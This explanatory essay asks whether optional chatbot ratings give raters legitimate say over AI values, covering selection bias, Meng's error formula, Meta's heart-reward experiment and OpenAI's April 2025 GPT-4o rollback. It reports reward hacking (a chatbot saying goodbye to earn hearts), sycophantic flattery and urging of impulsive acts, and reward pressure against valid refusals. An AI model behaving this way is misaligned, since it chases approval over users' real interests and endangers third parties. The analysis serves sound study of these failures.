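# Whether voluntary user ratings give legitimacy to the values of AI systems trained on them

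## User ratings and the two standards for judging them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but do not require them to. Some developers have trained later versions of their models partly on these ratings. This raises the question of whether the users who rate answers gain a say in the model's behavior that everyone else has reason to respect.

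Suppose a user asks a chatbot to work out where a former partner now lives. The chatbot refuses, and the user presses thumbs-down. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also stores the whole conversation when a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One rating will rarely matter alone, but many together can make the next version of the model slightly less likely to refuse, and that version may answer millions of people who had no part in the exchange. The former partner has a lot at stake in this change, but may never have used a chatbot.

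### Ratings, annotations and reward models

A user rating is an optional judgement of a model's answer by the person who received it. The most familiar form is a thumbs up or down. Users of Meta's chatbot can also press and hold a message to add a heart, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a training method around those hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. ChatGPT has also asked users whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the first, and given them a box for comments. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes these ChatGPT features and adds that users could not change a rating after submitting it.

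Before user ratings, developers relied mainly on paid annotators, who compare or score answers, usually under the developer's written guidelines. The developer recruits annotators and can drop those whose work it finds poor, but nobody recruits or instructs the users who click thumbs up or down. Han and colleagues see this as an advantage, because annotators' judgements reflect what researchers wrote into the guidelines, while real users have goals and values that the guidelines may miss. The drawback is that users have a stake in the answer, as the request for the former partner's address shows. An annotator following a privacy guideline would probably mark the refusal as correct, and has no use for the address. The user wanted the address, so their rating may partly reflect not getting it.

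People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers commonly build a reward model, a second model that learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate a new answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rating therefore affects the chatbot only through the reward model, which learns whatever patterns many ratings share. Han and colleagues observed that their reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users tend not to react warmly to a refusal even when it is the right answer.

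Developers also have to decide how to treat missing ratings, and neither of the two methods described here reveals what the users who gave no rating thought. Han and colleagues labelled each response by whether it had received a heart, so an answer that a user liked but did not rate went into the same category as one that a user hated. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes an earlier system, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa whose users could score a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended or stop the application without scoring it. Its developers trained a reward model on 4,340 scored dialogues, left out the unscored ones, and acknowledged in a footnote that this introduced "a significant bias".

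### Raters, users and affected people

A rater is a user who gives at least one rating. A user is anyone who talks to the model, whether or not they give ratings. Affected people are everyone whose life the model's behaviour makes better or worse. They include users who never rate and people who never use the model, such as a user's former partner or a job applicant whose letter an employer reads only in a chatbot's summary.

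The interface itself fixes one of these boundaries. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that a person has to prompt ChatGPT before rating anything, so the buttons are closed to non-users, and that groups affected by the technology have no direct means of influencing the feedback process. It is easy to slide from one group to another without noticing. Han and colleagues write of aligning models with "real user preferences", but every heart in their data comes from a rater. (They are careful to call the hearts practical proxies, and do not claim to measure satisfaction itself.)

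Inferring what people in general want from user ratings takes two steps. The first, from raters to all users, is largely statistical. It holds if users who rate answers are like those who do not, which a developer could in principle check. The second, from users to everyone the answers affect, is harder because the two groups can have opposed interests. For example, a user may want the address of a former partner who does not want to be found. Collecting more ratings will not reconcile their interests, and the former partner would be missing from the data even if every user rated every answer.

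### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision or decision-maker that gives people reason to accept the outcome even when they disagree with it. A citizen who thinks a new tax is foolish may still have reason to pay it because of how the legislature passed it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision has this standing. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this descriptive sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it. If a survey found that users trust a company more because it offers them a thumbs-down button, it would have measured perceived legitimacy, and the company might still be doing nothing to deserve the trust. Some theorists would not separate the two so sharply. David Beetham holds that power is legitimate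 when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing that it is legitimate.

Philosophers developed the idea of legitimacy mainly for states, but *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, treats it as a standard for all forms of governance, including international agencies and municipalities. Applying it to a private chatbot developer still takes some argument, because the developer passes no laws and a dissatisfied user, unlike many citizens, can usually go elsewhere. But the former partner cannot escape the effects of a model's refusal policy by closing an account, and in that respect the developer's decision resembles a public one.

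An outcome can be good without being legitimate, or the reverse. Suppose one executive, acting alone, sets the rule on address requests and happens to choose the one that serves everybody best. A person who dislikes the rule can grant that it is well chosen and still ask why that executive gets to choose. A fair vote, on the other hand, might adopt a rule that exposes people to stalkers. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state can impose a just social order in an inappropriate way, and that a legitimate state can fail to impose a just one. John Rawls accepts only the second possibility, since he thinks just institutions are necessarily legitimate.

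Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, held an older view that almost completely closes the gap. He thought the legitimacy of a law depends on whether it contributes to the happiness of the citizens. On that view, the executive needs no further credentials once the rule has proved to be the best one. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that such an argument will convince only those who stand to gain from the calculation, not those who stand to lose. The reply has some force here because a refusal rule also has losers, including users with innocent reasons for wanting an address. They may not see greater total happiness as a reason to accept the company's decision.

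### Preference utilitarianism

In its simplest form, preference utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, each counted equally. It differs from Bentham's utilitarianism in counting what people want rather than their happiness. In the case of the refusal, the relevant preferences are the user's wish for the address, the former partner's wish not to be found, and the wishes of everyone else affected by the same policy. A separate problem is how to add these wishes together when some matter far more to their holders than others do.

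Preference utilitarianism gives people's preferences the same weight whether or not they submitted ratings. It also attaches no importance in principle to who made the decision. A preference utilitarian can value participation as a way of finding out what people want, or because many people want to take part and that wish counts like any other. If a developer could learn everyone's preferences accurately without ratings, a preference utilitarian would see little reason to collect them.

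### Three roles for a judgement in training

What a user's rating is supposed to contribute therefore depends on which standard one applies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established method of training a chatbot on annotators' judgements. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds three views of what those judgements are for in the technical literature, which seldom makes any of them explicit.

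The first is extension, in which annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and try to answer as the designers would. If the designers think an annotator's judgement is wrong, they have no reason not to overrule it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly by how well the annotators' answers matched their own.

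On the evidence model, a judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something, and they would be irrational to disregard it. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether most people would find a word offensive. A developer checking doses wants annotators who know about medicine, while one estimating what a community finds offensive will normally want a group that represents that community.

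When annotators have authority, their judgement gives the designers a reason to act, whether or not it persuades them that anything is true. This authority depends on who the annotators are as a group, and a lone annotator does not have it. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" but sets conditions, the most important being that its members are a random or representative selection of the population.

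How designers should treat disagreement among annotators depends on the annotators' role. Suppose forty annotators in a hundred think a refusal was wrong. If the designers want the annotators to extend the designers' own view, they can treat the split as noise. If they are estimating what the population thinks, the split is part of what they are trying to measure, and recording only that "the refusal was right" discards it. If the annotators are exercising authority, the designers need a fair rule, such as majority rule, that gives the losing forty reason to accept the result.

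Coyne's scheme was written for annotators, and it is awkward to apply to raters because he takes the wording of an annotator's instructions as a clue to the role. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, while "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" suggests authority. A thumb icon has no such wording. The user who pressed it after the refusal may have meant that the chatbot misapplied its rules, or that no chatbot should have such a rule, or nothing beyond annoyance. Coyne warns that unclear instructions leave annotators pursuing different tasks, so that the reward model learns from a hodgepodge, and raters usually have no instructions to clarify.

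Developers' own descriptions do not settle the matter either, though they lean against treating ratings as authoritative. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained that signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down help teach its models how to apply the principles in its Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. On that description, users seem to help extend principles that the company supplies. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave a longer account of why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter and agree with its users too readily. It treated a thumbs-down as a sign that something had usually gone wrong, and described interpreting user feedback correctly as "ultimately our responsibility". This treats ratings as evidence, since a company that may interpret, discount or set aside ratings has not placed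 itself under the authority of the people who give them.

That would be acceptable if the company said so plainly. Coyne worries about developers who claim that user ratings play one role when they play another. A company that announced "our users decided this" while keeping the final word for itself would appear to pass responsibility for the model's behaviour to its users while retaining most of it.

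The participatory argument for user ratings makes a stronger claim than these developers do. Its proponents object that a small number of designers now decide how a model treats everyone, and Coyne too sees a risk of elitism and paternalism in this. They argue that ratings are open to every user and take a second to give. When a great many users press thumbs-down on some kind of refusal, they have expressed a view on a matter that concerns them, and proponents think the developer ought to give it weight even where its own staff disagree. This treats a rating as an exercise of authority, whereas a preference utilitarian treats it as evidence of what people prefer, to be used as far as it is reliable and replaced when something better comes along.

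One can hold both views. Coyne thinks authority and evidence combine more easily than any other pair, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries. People have reason to follow a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are chosen at random. With ratings, the two views differ on users who don't rate. If rating is a way of taking part, someone who could have rated and did not may have little complaint against a decision made by those who did. To the utilitarian, that person's preferences still count just as much, and the missing rating is missing data. So if raters differ from other users, the utilitarian will want to correct the totals, and a defender of participation has to explain why the correction does not override the people who took the trouble to rate.

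## Who chooses to rate

Because few users rate answers, it matters whether raters differ from everyone else. How common rating appears depends a great deal on whether one counts messages, conversations or users.

### How rare ratings are

Han and colleagues report that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. Adding a heart takes slightly more effort than giving a thumbs-up, and the figure excludes thumbs ratings, which Meta collected separately.

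*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from spring 2025 for 372 Google developers who used Cider Chat, an in-house coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each answer. The developers rated about 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%), and these ratings fell in about 120 of about 6,300 conversations (2%). Nam and colleagues think developers rarely rate answers because they lack the motivation to interrupt their work. The sample included only developers who had made more than ten requests, so the figures leave out anyone who tried the tool just a few times.

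Rating was much more common on BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed its conversations up to November of that year, before using them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They found that 31% of users had rated something and 19% of conversations contained a rating, but users had rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. A company could truthfully describe these same ratings by saying that almost a third of its users had given their views, or that users had left 24 of every 25 messages unrated. Conversations averaged about 23 messages, so even someone who seldom rated had many chances to do so at least once.

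BlenderBot is probably a poor guide to the chatbots people use now. Its data cover only users who agreed to let Meta release their conversations, and some visitors to a research demo will have come to test it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of users' unintentional signals, cites earlier work that puts the share of users who give feedback such as thumbs at only 1–3%. That range is inexact without a time period, because someone who rates once a year would count as a rater over a year but not on most days. Developers cannot easily raise the share by asking more often, because frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied, according to research the study cites.

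Users who do not rate answers still react to them. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, treating a message such as "this doesn't work, fix it now" as a judgment of the previous answer. They found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a rating. The classifier agreed with the researchers' own labels in 75% of the cases they checked. So in this group, most visible reactions never became ratings. About seven turns had a negative tone for every one with a positive tone, which may be because developers have to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing by thanking the tool.

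### What is known about raters

A company can see which accounts rate and how often, but OpenAI does not publish the number or characteristics of ChatGPT's raters, so Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed users in May 2023. They posted the survey on their own social media accounts, on forums for AI developers and enthusiasts, and on a Discord server for ChatGPT users. They also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, where a screening survey asked whether people used chatbots and had submitted feedback. Of the 526 people who gave usable responses, 76% had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, but this figure cannot be used to estimate how many users rate, because the researchers were looking for people who had done so.

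Of the respondents, 63.1% were men and 77.5% were between 18 and 34. More than half lived in continental Europe and under 5% in North America. About a fifth worked or had worked in AI or data science.

Daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the link was weak (Cramér's V was 0.166, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Cooper and Zafiroglu found no significant link between giving such ratings and age, gender, region or work in AI. This is only weak evidence that raters resemble ordinary users in these respects, because the tests could easily have missed a large difference between the two groups. The tests covered 497 of the respondents, all of whom had come through the same channels, and most of them had used the thumbs. In the full survey, about a third of the 126 people who had not used the thumbs had given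 feedback in another way.

Even a weak link between rating and frequency of use can matter, because ratings accumulate. Among the 400 respondents who had used the thumbs, 5.8% said they did so every time they used ChatGPT and 12.0% said they rarely did. Someone who opens ChatGPT daily and rates half the time leaves about 15 ratings a month, while someone who opens it once a month and also rates half the time leaves one every two months. If a reward model treats all ratings alike, the first person has thirty times as much influence on it. These self-reports are probably too high, though. Over half of these respondents said they rated at least half the times they used ChatGPT, and nothing in the logs from Meta or Google suggests that ordinary users rate nearly that often.

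The survey also included a question about motives, but only for the 152 people who had added written comments, so it cannot show why people rate without commenting. Contributing to AI development was the most common motive by a wide margin, followed by commenting on a particular use, reporting a bug and suggesting a feature. Expressing social or ethical concerns was the least common of the listed motives. These people seem to have thought of themselves mainly as testers helping to improve a product, not as citizens with a say in its values, although a person can affect a decision without thinking of themselves as having a say in it.

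Only 17 of the 152 (11.2%) said they had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and 29% agreed that the company had addressed their reasons for writing. If few people who write get an answer, the larger number who only click a rating have little way of learning whether it had any effect.

Of the 78 respondents who explained why they had given no feedback, 27 (34.6%) said they did not know they could, which was the most common reason. Another seven were unsure how. This weakens the argument that people have little ground for complaint if they could have rated but didn't. Someone who has never noticed the button has not decided to leave the matter to others, any more than someone who never heard of an election has decided to abstain. The sample is small, and buttons may have become more familiar since 2023, but a developer who wants to treat not rating as a choice would first need to show that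 users know they can rate.

Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their respondents do not statistically represent ChatGPT users in general or those who submit feedback. The respondents were also early adopters, surveyed at a time when two polls found that 14% and 16% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The survey is good evidence that some users do not know about the buttons and that some raters think of themselves as testers, but it cannot be used to estimate how common either is today.

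### Selection by satisfaction

Whether a user's opinion of an answer affects the decision to rate it matters more here than the user's age or sex. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the user and 200 do not. Annoyance makes dissatisfied users more likely to rate, so 5% of them do, compared with 1% of satisfied users. The developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so 44% of the ratings are positive, although the chatbot satisfied its users 80% of the time. Every rating in this example is honest and entered correctly, so the whole error comes from who rated.

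Cooper and Zafiroglu's findings on non-raters slightly support this pattern. Seventeen of the 78 said they were satisfied and felt no need to submit feedback. Only one was dissatisfied and submitted none because it seemed pointless.

The BlenderBot data allow a better test, because Meta also paid annotators to judge samples of the bot's messages. About 48% of users' ratings were thumbs-up, while the annotators called about 83% of the bot's messages good. Part of that gap is disagreement, since the annotators approved of 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. To separate disagreement from selection, one can use only the annotators' verdicts for both rated and unrated messages. The counts that Xu and colleagues published imply that about 68% of the rated messages were good by this standard, against 82.5% of the unrated ones. Users had rated about 3% of the good messages and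 7% of the bad ones. Bad messages were therefore roughly twice as likely to be rated, a skew in the same direction as in the invented case but milder.

Ratings can also skew positive. If 5% of the satisfied users and 1% of the dissatisfied ones had rated the same 1,000 answers, the developer would have received 40 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, or 95% positive. Ratings of Claude are mostly favourable. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 560,000 rated interactions for *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations in which Claude might weaken users' own judgement. The share of positive ratings was 75.7% in October 2024, 72.8% that December and 83.7% in October 2025.

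Figures like these show that people use the buttons for more than complaints. They do not show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate, because that depends on how satisfied all users were, including those who did not rate. A result of about 76% positive could come from users who liked 94% of answers but were five times as likely to rate the ones they disliked, or from users who liked only half of the answers but were three times as likely to rate the ones they liked. The developer would see about the same result in both cases, and collecting more ratings would not distinguish them.

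Research on online reviews points to a third pattern. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu, Lo and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier work showing that customers with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post a review than the "silent majority" with moderate ones. Reviewers may also judge a hotel by the one or two things that made the strongest impression on them. Sharma and colleagues describe Claude's raters as a self-selected group that may similarly over-report both notably helpful and notably bad exchanges. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings have no middle option, so a developer cannot tell from the totals that lukewarm users are missing, whereas a lack of three-star ratings would be noticeable on a five-star scale.

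Some kinds of conversation also produce more ratings than others. Han and colleagues noticed that users send more hearts when they are bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and that they often send one to end a conversation warmly. A person who asks about a tax deadline and gets the right date may be just as well served, but has less reason to send a heart. A reward model trained on hearts will therefore get far more data about warmth than about this kind of factual help.

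This kind of selection is a particular problem for contested rules, such as the one on requests for a former partner's address. Only users who ask for an address see the refusal, so the people who can rate it are mostly people it has frustrated. Other users may think the rule is a good one, but they never ask, so they have no refusal to rate. Even if everyone who was refused gave a rating, the ratings would reflect only the opinions of people who wanted an address. A developer who took them for the opinions of users in general could badly misjudge how much support the rule has.

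### Why a million ratings can be worth ten

Popular chatbots have so many users that even a tiny share of them yields an enormous number of ratings. Random errors cancel out in a sample of that size, but an error that comes from who rated does not, because it pushes the total in the same direction each time. In the invented case above, a million answers with the same rates of rating would give 8,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, which is still 44% thumbs-up.

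In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the size of this error. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets it out, the gap between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population is the product of three terms. For ratings, it reads:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of users who rate, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion among all users, which measures how far their opinions spread around the average. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between having rated and holding a favourable opinion. It is zero when raters are as happy as other users, positive when they are happier and negative when they are less happy.

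The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. Raters' average opinion differs from everyone's by the covariance between rating and opinion, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, which are σ for opinion and √(f(1 − f)) for whether someone rated. Dividing by f gives ρσ√((1 − f) / f). This holds exactly for any group of raters, however they came to rate, provided their ratings record their opinions correctly.

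Suppose a service has a billion users, one in a thousand of them rates, and ρ is 0.01. Then f is 0.001, the square root is about 31.6, and the error is about 0.32 standard deviations. A simple random sample of n people typically misses by σ divided by the square root of n, which is 0.32 standard deviations when n is about ten. The developer therefore learns no more about average opinion from its million raters than it would from the honest answers of ten randomly chosen users.

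If 80% of all users are satisfied, σ is 0.4 and the error is about 13 percentage points. The ratings would show about 67% satisfaction if unhappy users rated more readily, or 93% if happy users did. But the usual margin of error for a million responses is only about a tenth of a percentage point. As Meng wrote, "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves", and a developer who reported that margin would be very sure of a figure that was off by about 13 points.

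A correlation of 0.01 can do this much damage because, when only one user in a thousand rates, even a large difference in people's readiness to rate produces a small correlation. In the example with 80% satisfied, a correlation of 0.01 between dissatisfaction and rating means that about 163 in every 100,000 dissatisfied users rate, against 84 in every 100,000 satisfied ones. That ratio of about two to one is close to BlenderBot's, but BlenderBot's users rated far more often, so the correlation there is larger, at about 0.07. When put into the formula, Xu and colleagues' counts imply that the roughly 107,000 rated messages were as poor a guide to the bot's overall quality as a random sample of about eight.

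In a better-known case, from elections, *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) considers using a sample of 2.3 million potential voters, about 1% of eligible Americans, to estimate Donald Trump's share of the vote. The estimate would have been no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of about 400 people who all replied truthfully. The formula implies that a correlation of only about 0.005 is enough to cause this loss of accuracy.

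Random sampling works because it makes people's opinions uncorrelated, on average, with whether they are in the sample. Any chance correlation shrinks as the population grows, roughly as one over the square root of the population size, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains. For a billion users that is about 0.00003, so a correlation of 0.01 is about 300 times as large as chance would produce. When users choose whether to rate, the correlation need not shrink as the population grows.

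The number of ratings therefore matters less than the share of users who give them. If a million out of two million users rated, and ρ were still 0.01, the square root would be 1 and the ratings would be as accurate as a random sample of 10,000. A developer gets no such improvement if its service grows but the same small fraction of users rates. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies Meng's ideas to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election and works out how a larger sample affects a poll's stated confidence when the share who respond and the correlation stay the same. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the margin of error but leaves the actual error unchanged, so the truth lies twice as many margins of error from the estimate.

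*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Two very large surveys were less accurate than a much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos. But small samples are not good in themselves, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure. The Axios–Ipsos poll did better because of how it had found its respondents. This comparison required an independent count of vaccinations. A chatbot developer has no official count of satisfied users, and the ratings alone do not show how satisfaction correlates with choosing to rate, so the developer would have to find out separately what a random sample of non-raters thought.

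*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys*, argues that Meng's measure covers only sampling errors, not others such as people misreading a question. It also defends one of the two large surveys, the COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey, on the ground that its designers wanted to detect sudden changes in particular places and needed a very large sample for that. A survey that is off by the same amount every week can still show a rise or a fall. By the same reasoning, if thumbs-down ratings double the day after an update, a developer has good reason to investigate, even without knowing what share of users are unhappy overall.

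This defence holds only while the mix of raters stays roughly constant, and Claude's seems to have changed. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated interactions about software development fell over the year, while the share about subjects such as personal relationships and mental health grew. They offer several explanations, including that better models leave programmers with fewer basic failures to report, but they cannot say how far the changes reflect the model, its users or only the users who rate. The same uncertainty applies to the rise in positive ratings from 75.7% to 83.7%. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by assigning users at random to two versions of a model and comparing the ratings, as Meta did when it tested the chatbots it had trained on hearts. The two groups then start out alike, so a difference in ratings must come from the models. But that difference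 may only reflect how many pleased users bother to press the button, and the company may learn nothing from it about the 999 messages in a thousand that received no heart.

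## How ratings change a model's behaviour

Answers that nobody rates can still affect training. When Han and colleagues built Meta's reward model, they used answers without a heart reaction as examples of what the chatbot should do less often. This was one of several choices that determined what the chatbot learned from users' heart reactions.

### From hearts to a reward

Meta first had to pick a signal from users, and its options included hearts, thumbs, the tone of the user's next message and whether the user came back the next day. It compared hearts and thumbs by how well a new user's first-day ratings predicted whether that person would still be active in the second week. After adjusting for how heavily people used the chatbot on their first day, it found that a rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up went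 with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted that people would keep using its product. People tend to return to things that serve them well, but they also return out of habit.

The researchers then assembled a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer had received a heart or 0 if it had not. A million ordinary messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The researchers therefore oversampled the hearted answers until they made up 10% of the data. They trained a small language model on this set to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart.

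The other 900,000 examples are not 900,000 bad answers. If users were content with 80% of the answers they left unrated, then 720,000 of the zeros belong to answers that people liked. What the reward model learns to predict is therefore roughly a product:

chance of a heart = chance that the answer pleases the user × chance that a pleased user adds a heart

Suppose a plain answer about a tax deadline pleases 95% of the people who receive it, and one pleased user in 5,000 adds a heart. A warm farewell pleases only 70%, but one pleased user in 200 adds a heart. The chance of a heart is about 0.02% for the tax answer and 0.35% for the farewell, so the reward model should score the farewell much higher, even though the tax answer pleases a larger share of users. Oversampling multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for both answers, which raises their scores but leaves their order unchanged.

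The chatbot wrote four answers to the same prompt, and the researchers updated it towards the one with the best score. Training therefore never compared a tax answer with a farewell, and differences between topics largely cancelled out, but differences in style still affected which answer scored best. If two answers about the deadline are equally correct and one ends with a cheerful good wish, the cheerful one is more likely to get a heart, and so the chatbot is more likely to be updated towards it.

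Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from single labelled answers instead of the usual pairs, in which an annotator picks the better of two. On a public dataset, this lowered accuracy by only about 3%. But every zero in that dataset marked an answer that an annotator had compared with another and rejected, so the test doesn't show how much harm it does to count a missing rating as a zero.

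The reward model predicted hearts well. It would score a random hearted answer above a random unhearted one about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users. The researchers suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block the release of any version predicted to earn fewer hearts, so hearts could affect which models Meta launches as well as how it trains them. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers expected it to be useful only for tone or style.

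To reduce the reward model's bias against valid refusals, the researchers tried removing unsafe examples from its training data with a simple safety filter, but this helped only slightly. They left the data largely unfiltered and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. If the same bias applied to requests for a former partner's address, training on hearts would make the chatbot more likely to answer. The former partner's protection would then depend on how annotators had trained the safety reward model and how much weight Meta gave it.

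### Meta's live test

Han and colleagues trained three variants of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave the same weights to helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), which were scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgements. The researchers then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the variants, and each variant answered at least a million prompts. The hearts per million below are calculated from the rates they report.

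| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The 28% increase is very unlikely to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its published margin of error runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, and the true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and add many hearts.

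Han and colleagues report losses in helpfulness of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the helpfulness score is arbitrary. The model that produces the score was trained on pairs of answers by a standard method, in which the difference between two scores determines the odds that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other. If the published averages are on that scale, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss for a single answer, but a chatbot gives a great many answers. The loss is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

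The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Both variants trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, the variant with the higher heart weight kept saying goodbye in response to a series of gibberish messages.

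The chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who had just started talking to it because, in its training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. People often send a heart when they leave a conversation, so the reward model credited the farewell for hearts that earlier messages may have earned. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

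At the higher weight, every million answers received about 280 more hearts, and about 20,800 more of them contained "bye", or about 74 for each extra heart. Some of those goodbyes were surely welcome, but the change affected everyone who used that variant, and almost none of its answers received a heart before or after the change.

Among the ten most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These uses resemble the conversations in which people were already giving the most hearts. Training had therefore strengthened what earlier raters liked, in the settings where they had liked it, and the researchers also measured success by hearts. The increase shows that the training achieved its target, but the experiment did not measure whether people were better off.

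### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also trained a model on user ratings, and it released this one to everyone. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

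OpenAI trains model updates with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

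The company called this an early assessment and did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumb ratings, so its account cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from them. Meta's experiment is stronger evidence of cause because its variants differed only in the weight given to hearts. But it measured tone and helpfulness, not whether the chatbot had become more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

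Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. No test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' misgivings against the users' apparent approval. It launched the update, and later called that decision the wrong one.

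The users' verdict was less independent than it looked. OpenAI's live tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model better at earning a thumbs-up, the model will tend to do well on a test that counts those ratings, whatever else has changed. The testers were a useful check because they were judging something other than whether the model would earn a thumbs-up.

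After the rollout finished on Friday, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback therefore helped to reverse the update, although user ratings had probably helped to cause the problem.

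Afterwards OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when live tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that the company also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to explore ways of bringing "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. OpenAI already had an enormous number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it evidently did not think they were enough to provide that kind of feedback.

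### Who decides how much a rating counts

In Meta's experiment, the same million examples produced two quite different chatbots, and the only difference in their training was a number that the researchers chose. The researchers judged that 0.1 struck a healthy balance, and they may well have been right, but none of the users who pressed a heart had expressed an opinion about what the number should be.

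Users cannot use a heart button to indicate how much weight hearts should get relative to safety, or whether a heart should count for more than a thumbs-down. However many ratings a company collects, it has to settle these questions in some other way, such as by surveying users or letting an outside body decide. At Meta and OpenAI, staff set the weights.

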